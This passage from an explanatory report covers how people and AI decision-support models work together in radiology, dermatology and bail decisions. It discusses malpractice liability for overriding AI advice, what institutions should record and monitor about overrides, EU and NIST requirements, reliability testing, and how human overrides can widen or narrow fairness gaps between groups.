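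For physicians, the pressure comes partly from malpractice law. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. The researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the results for the brain bleed case.

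| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 79% of jurors sided with the patient. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

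These results give radiologists a selfish reason to order more follow-up tests. The typical radiologist from an earlier section recommends follow-up at a risk of one third. After an AI alert, that cut-off drops to about 25% if a miss becomes worse for the radiologist in proportion to the chance of losing a lawsuit, which rises from 50% to 73%. Some of the extra tests would find disease, but the cut-off drops because of fear of a lawsuit, not evidence about the patient.

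The experiment covered only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the patient was harmed. Participants read short descriptions and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The study therefore shows how an alert can change people's view of a mistake, but not how often radiologists who override AI will lose in court.

The type of advice matters too. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated a US experiment with 2,000 adults from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In each version of the experiment's story, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. The table shows how reasonable 1,202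 US adults in the repeat experiment considered the physician's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Gave the standard dose | Gave the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 5.45 | 5.16 |
| Went against the AI | 5.03 | 4.74 |

Following the AI added 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. A physician who rejects unusual advice loses the benefit of following the AI but gains the benefit of giving the standard dose, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues found no clear difference between accepting and rejecting such advice. A physician who rejects standard advice loses both benefits. In a sample of 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts that advise German courts, rejecting standard advice also scored lower than accepting it (5.31 compared with 6.03).

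Many radiologists don't seem worried about their legal position when they override an AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 respondents, 32% were concerned about this. A similar share said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether either group changed its diagnoses.

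A hospital can reduce the pressure by having radiologists read scans twice. In a follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a missed brain bleed, 75% found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once and 53% with one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. If radiologists do the first reading before they see the AI's result, the hospital also gets a record of their unaided judgment. However, it has to include the time for the second reading in its costs.

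New laws could change these incentives. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations to bear responsibility when they require the use of a product that causes harm. At present, contracts may leave physicians exposed to liability. In an Alabama lawsuit over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

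### What to record for each case

An organisation can't reconstruct most of this information later, so the software should record it from the first day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) recommends a similar record that links source data, recommendation, decision and effect.

- The inputs the model received, its version and settings, and its full output.
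- What the screen displayed, and when. In Allegheny County, researchers could study the wrong scores only because they had both the displayed scores and the data to recalculate the correct ones.
- Who decided the case, and how it reached that person. Random assignment among the staff on duty costs little and makes a study like the one by Angelova and colleagues possible.
- The person's unaided answer, in a random sample of cases.
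- The final decision, the time it took and any approval it needed.
- The reason for an override, written before the outcome is known. The form should distinguish a fact the model lacked, a different reading of the same facts, and a different view of the costs.
- The outcome, its date and source, or a note that the decision hid it.

People should also give reasons for a random sample of the model's answers that they accept. If they have to explain only their overrides, accepting becomes the quickest way to finish a case. A supervisor who reviews only overrides will never see the mistakes that people made by following the model. An independent reviewer who doesn't know the model's answer should examine random samples of both accepted and overridden cases.

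### When to investigate

Some variation in the override rate is normal. If people usually override 18% of recommendations and handle 600 cases a month, chance alone will rarely take the monthly rate below 13% or above 23%. An organisation should set such limits in advance for each kind of case, with separate limits for lenient and harsh overrides, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other and leave the overall rate unchanged.

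| Sign | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An input is suddenly zero or missing much more often | A software fault | Stop showing the output and recalculate recent cases |
| The override rate moves outside its usual limits | Different cases, a fault or new habits | Compare the case mix, then review a random sample |
| People override more than twice as often as the model is wrong | Most overrides must be wrong if the questions are yes-or-no | Find out which kinds of right answer people reject |
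| Overrides almost stop and decisions get much faster | People may have stopped checking | Test them on old cases that the model got wrong |
| Unaided accuracy falls on a fixed set of old cases | Loss of skill | Schedule regular practice without the model |
| Overrides change after an update | The model makes different mistakes | Run both versions on the same past cases |
| Acceptance jumps after a lawsuit, a news story or before an election | Fear of blame | Compare the reasons people gave before and after |

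A single serious injury or violent crime after an override also deserves a review, but the reviewers should examine similar cases in which the decision-maker accepted the model's answer. Otherwise they may tighten the rules on overrides because of one memorable failure, much as the weaker bail judges detained more low-risk people after hearing about a crime that someone else had committed.

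## Checking that the team is reliable and fair

A team can perform well on average and still have serious problems. Reliability tests check whether the team does well with one physician and badly with another, or does well only when the model is right. Fairness tests check whether it makes most of its mistakes on one group of patients or defendants.

### What the main frameworks ask for

In 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a questionnaire built around seven requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Both documents are voluntary, and they overlap a lot.

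| Concern | Expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| The system works and keeps working | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| People stay in control | Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic |
| It treats groups fairly | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| People can find out how it works | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
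| Someone answers for it | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| It protects personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| It is good for society | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

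These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, and it covers quality management, so a hospital can't yet look up an official test of accuracy or oversight.

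Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it sets no test of whether their overrides improve decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a supplier can warn radiologists about the bias, but the hospital decides how many cases they read in an hour.

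Warnings help somewhat. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with an AI system's advice. When the advice was wrong, people told that the system was 20% wrong made errors 13% of the time. The error rate was 20% among people told that it was 80% correct, which is equivalent, and 29% among people told nothing about its accuracy.

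### Testing the model

The usual tests of a model cover calibration, performance on unfamiliar data and consistency, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal risk scores check calibration. Most give the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a person who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. In one review, pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. In another, tools used in sentencing scored between 0.42 and 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

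Some of that spread comes from comparing different tools, and some from chance, since the spread narrows in larger studies. Even so, a court can't assume that a tool will do as well locally as it did elsewhere. The court should test the tool on its own recent cases, and a hospital should do the same for each site and type of scanner. Both should also test how their tools handle likely faults, such as blank fields, because the wrong scores in Allegheny County came from inputs that were often zero.

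Consistency matters most for language models, which can answer the same question differently on different days. A tester runs each case several times, then rewords it without changing the facts. If a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and fails on the same ones every time, two runs will never disagree. If each answer instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, two runs will disagree on 18% of cases on average.

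Users can learn to override mistakes that follow a pattern, but running the model again won't remove them. If the mistakes are random, users can't learn when to override them, but taking the majority answer of three runs would raise this model's accuracy from 90% to about 97%. Most real models make both kinds of mistake.

### Testing the team

A patient is treated by one physician, so the spread between physicians matters as well as their average. Suppose 20 physicians each decide 50 cases with a model, and their accuracy averages 85% with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Subtracting the variances (√(7² − 5²)) leaves a real spread of about 5 points, which puts most of the physicians between 75% and 95%. A hospital can compare this with the spread when the same physicians work without the model. A model that mainly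 helps the weakest physicians may be worth having even if the average barely changes.

The other essential test is how the team does when the model is wrong. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians' final answers were right in 90% of the cases where CORA was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong. Before seeing CORA's wrong answers, the physicians had been right in 52% of those cases.

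These two figures show how far the model could decline before it did harm:

- team's accuracy = model's accuracy × 90% + (1 − model's accuracy) × 34%

With CORA at 87.5% accuracy, this calculation gives the 82.6% that the team achieved. If CORA's accuracy fell to about 66%, the team would score 70.8%, the same as the physicians alone. Below 66% or so, the physicians would do better without CORA. The calculation assumes that they would respond to right and wrong answers as before, although they might grow more sceptical as mistakes became common. The hospital can still use this threshold to decide when to switch the model off.

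Training people to evaluate AI answers doesn't fully protect them from wrong ones. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases with AI suggestions. Physicians whose suggestions were all accurate averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases would have been about 23 points lower. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

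### Physicians who saw the evidence and kept the label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice a faulty model once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether that patient recovered.

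The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118 physicians, patients had a 70% chance of recovery whether or not they took it. Afterwards, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
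|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

If the patients in the first experiment had been real, the labels would have harmed some of them. Each physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "less sensitive" group than in the other group, and about five of those ten needed the drug to recover.

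The label also affected the evidence that physicians collected. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the drug. This can't fully explain why physicians overrated the drug, because they left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and still rated it 47. Both high ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so physicians may have counted recoveries among the treated patients and ignored the untreated ones. But treated patients recovered equally often under both labels, so something else, probably the label itself, must have made the ratings differ between the two labels.

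Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and weren't told whether anyone had tested the AI system. No comparison group saw labels from another source. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among internet users, so the effect may come from labels in general and have little to do with AI. In the first experiment, physicians' use of the drug did not detectably depend on how reliable they thought the AI was or how they felt about AI in general.

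The experiments are too artificial to show how often this happens in clinics, but they are a good reason not to rely on users to report that a model has stopped working. Someone else has to compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients under each label, which is possible only if physicians sometimes don't follow the label.

### Is complementarity a goal or a piece of evidence?

Ferrario and colleagues argued in January 2026 that researchers have given complementarity the wrong job. They start from the position of a patient or regulator who has to decide whether to accept a team's answer. On their view, which they take from a theory called computational reliabilism, accepting it is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that usually gives adequate answers to cases of that kind. Nobody can observe reliability directly, so people have to infer it from three kinds of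 evidence:

- how well the team performs, including how it handles mistakes
- whether the task, the data and the tests meet the standards of the field
- whether the institution trains users, monitors results and controls updates

A record of complementarity belongs to the first kind. A process can be reliable without it, since no team can beat a model that is always right, yet a physician who simply accepted that model's answers would still be part of a reliable process. Complementarity doesn't guarantee reliability either, because it only compares the team's performance with that of the human and the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a compliance target.

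A simple calculation supports their conclusion. Suppose a model is more accurate than the physicians, and the team's answer differs from the model's in 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A team that is no better than the model will still be right in more than half of those ten cases 38% of the time, by luck. A team that is right in 65% of such disagreements on average will do so 75% of the time. Outscoring the model therefore only doubles the odds that the team is really better. A test ten times larger hardly changes this, because a team that is no better would still outscore the model 46% of the time. The size of the gain is much stronger evidence. If the team were right in 65 of 100 disagreements, luck would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a result that good less than once in 500 tests.

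The argument goes too far where a model could decide alone, as with the routine skin photographs in the first section. There, the team's goal is to beat the model. Ferrario and colleagues come close to accepting this when they ask whether the gain in accuracy is worth the time or money it takes. They propose dividing the gain by that time or money and comparing the result with a minimum that the institution has set and justified in advance.

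They also give no rule for combining the three kinds of evidence, and they allow strong governance to make up for limited complementarity. That is reasonable if the team is accurate in absolute terms. But good training records can't make an inaccurate team reliable, so a hospital should first set a minimum level of accuracy and then use the other evidence to judge whether the team's accuracy will last.

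A process that is reliable for most patients can also be unreliable for some. Under Donahue and colleagues' assumptions, even a team that achieves complementarity can't improve on the person deciding alone for every type of case. If the type that doesn't improve consists mostly of cases from one group of patients, this is also a fairness problem.

### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such scores reoffended. Both sides had correct figures but used different definitions of fairness.

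- Equal error rates: the false positive rate (the share of people wrongly flagged among those who would have been fine) is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate (the share missed among those who would not).
- Predictive parity: among the people flagged, the same share in each group turn out to be rightly flagged.

The two usually can't both hold when the groups' base rates differ, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. In this hypothetical example, each group has 100 defendants, and the model flags three-quarters of those who would miss court.

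| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Flags that are right | 71% | 48% | 71% |

Group B has fewer people to flag rightly and more people to flag wrongly. If the model makes errors at the same rates as in group A, a flag in group B is right less than half the time. Making flags equally trustworthy means cutting the wrong flags in group B to 6, and then an innocent person in group A is almost three times as likely to be flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, expresses the conflict in one equation:

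- false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × share caught

Here b is the group's base rate and v is the share of flags that are right. If two groups have the same v and the same share caught but different b, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both false positive rates zero, and a model whose flags are all wrong.

The base rates may be misleading. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's recorded rate of reoffending will be too high. Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that risk tools use age but not race, and that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger.

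Both definitions are useful to a team. Predictive parity is a sensible test of the model's output, because the judge needs a flag to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. Defendants bear the consequences of the final decision, so its error rates need checking too. Unequal error rates call for an explanation, but they don't prove that the judge is biased, because they can arise when a court applies one risk cut-off to groups with different risks.

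### An even-handed model and an uneven team

Overrides can create a gap between groups that wasn't in the model's recommendations. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 75 would appear in court and 25 would not. In each group, the model recommends cash bail for 20 of the 25 who would not appear and, wrongly, for 15 of the 75 who would. The judge then overrides some of these recommendations and grants signature bonds.

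| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the model | 15 | 15 |
| Cleared by a right override | 10 | 4 |
| Still facing needless cash bail | 5 | 11 |
| False positive rate, model | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, team | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| Released by a wrong override | 5 | 2 |
| Overrides that were right | 67% | 67% |

The base rates are equal, so nothing prevents equal treatment. The model treats both groups equally on every measure, but the team does not. A defendant in group 2 who would have appeared is more than twice as likely to face needless bail as one in group 1. Auditing the model would not reveal this, nor would auditing how often overrides are right, because the judge's overrides are equally accurate in both groups. The gap arises because the judge so rarely overrides the model for group 2.

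Banning overrides would close the gap by making needless bail more common in both groups. A better response depends on the cause. The judge may be biased, defence lawyers may have less time with defendants in group 2, or those defendants' records may lack the facts that justify an exception. The gap could also be due to chance, since with 15 wrongly flagged people in each group, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

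To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 25%, a real audit would need about 1,100 people in each group who would have appeared in court without cash bail. The court can't identify all of these people, because once a judge imposes cash bail, it can't observe whether the person would have appeared without it. A randomised trial can still show how a tool changes each group's errors. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear improvement for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women.

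### What people have done to the gaps

In several studies, people widened gaps between groups. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had online participants predict defendants' behaviour with and without a risk score. Seeing the score raised predictions of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. In their 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, seeing risk scores made participants give risk more weight when deciding whom to detain, which slightly increased the racial gap in detention. Someone can therefore read every score correctly and still widen a gap by giving risk more weight. The participants weren't judges, so these experiments are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

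Albright found a similar problem among real judges in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Racial gaps in bail then grew, for two reasons. Judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the new default more often.

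The second reason can create a gap even if every judge is impartial. Suppose one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and follows the lenient default for 80% of each group, while another sees 50 white and 50 Black defendants and follows it for 40% of each group. Together, they give the lenient decision to 66% of the white defendants but only 47% of the Black defendants. To close this gap, the court would have to reduce the variation between judges, because retraining individual judges to avoid bias would not help. In Virginia, too, Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts that seemed to use risk scores most.

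A fair model doesn't guarantee a fair team in medicine either. Groh and colleagues (2024) had dermatologists and general physicians diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with help from a system designed to be equally accurate on light and dark skin. Both groups became more accurate, but the general physicians improved more on light skin than on dark, which widened the existing gap in their accuracy.

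In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

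This is hard to fix by asking overseers to be more careful. A loan officer sees one applicant at a time, and each refusal may look reasonable. Article 14 gives individuals the power to override, but discrimination often shows up only across hundreds of decisions, so someone also has to examine the totals.

People can also narrow a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions by hotline workers in Allegheny County. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. With the workers deciding, the difference was 9 points. The workers said in interviews that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm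 handled badly.

That comparison is only with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show whether giving the workers a score widened or narrowed the gap they would have had without one. A smaller gap in investigations is an improvement only if children at risk still get help, and the results on accuracy were mixed. Judges may also be able to correct a model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, and a judge who knew this could take it into account.

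The results differ partly because the hotline workers had case records and experience of the algorithm's weaknesses, while the professionals in the European experiment had little guidance on when to override. Nobody can tell from a job title or an oversight policy whether overrides will widen or narrow a gap, so each institution has to measure the effect of its own overrides.

### What a combined report should contain

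Ferrario and colleagues offer a 14-item checklist for reporting on a team. It covers the main points about governance, but it leaves out several of the tests above. A report that a court, hospital or lender could act on would include:

- The decision, the people it affects, the model's version, and who may use it and how.
- The errors of the person alone, the team and, where it is a real option, the model alone. Give the size of each difference with its margin of error, the assumed costs of mistakes and the time taken.
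- The model's calibration, its results at each site and on recent cases, and how often its answer changes when someone repeats or rewords a case.
- The spread between users, with and without the model.
- The team's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, next to people's unaided accuracy on the same cases, and the level of model accuracy at which the team stops being better than the person alone.
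- For each group, the number of people, the base rate, the share of flags that are right, and the false positive and false negative rates of both the model and the final decisions.
- For each group, how often people override the model in each direction and how often they are right. Adoption and resistance rates belong here too if the institution records unaided answers.
- Which decisions hide their outcomes, and how much the results could change under the best and worst assumptions about them.
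- The fairness measure that the institution chose before seeing the results, its reasons, and the gap that would trigger an investigation.
- The person responsible for acting on a bad result, with the power to suspend the model.

Comparing groups requires data on race, health or other sensitive characteristics, which many institutions avoid collecting. European privacy law restricts the use of such data, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) widens an exception. Organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as their suppliers, may process the data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

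Some groups will be too small for a clear answer. The report should then give the range of gaps that the data can't rule out, because a finding of "no significant difference" among 40 patients is compatible with a very large gap. The institution can combine several years of cases, or pool its data with other institutions that use the same model and workflow.
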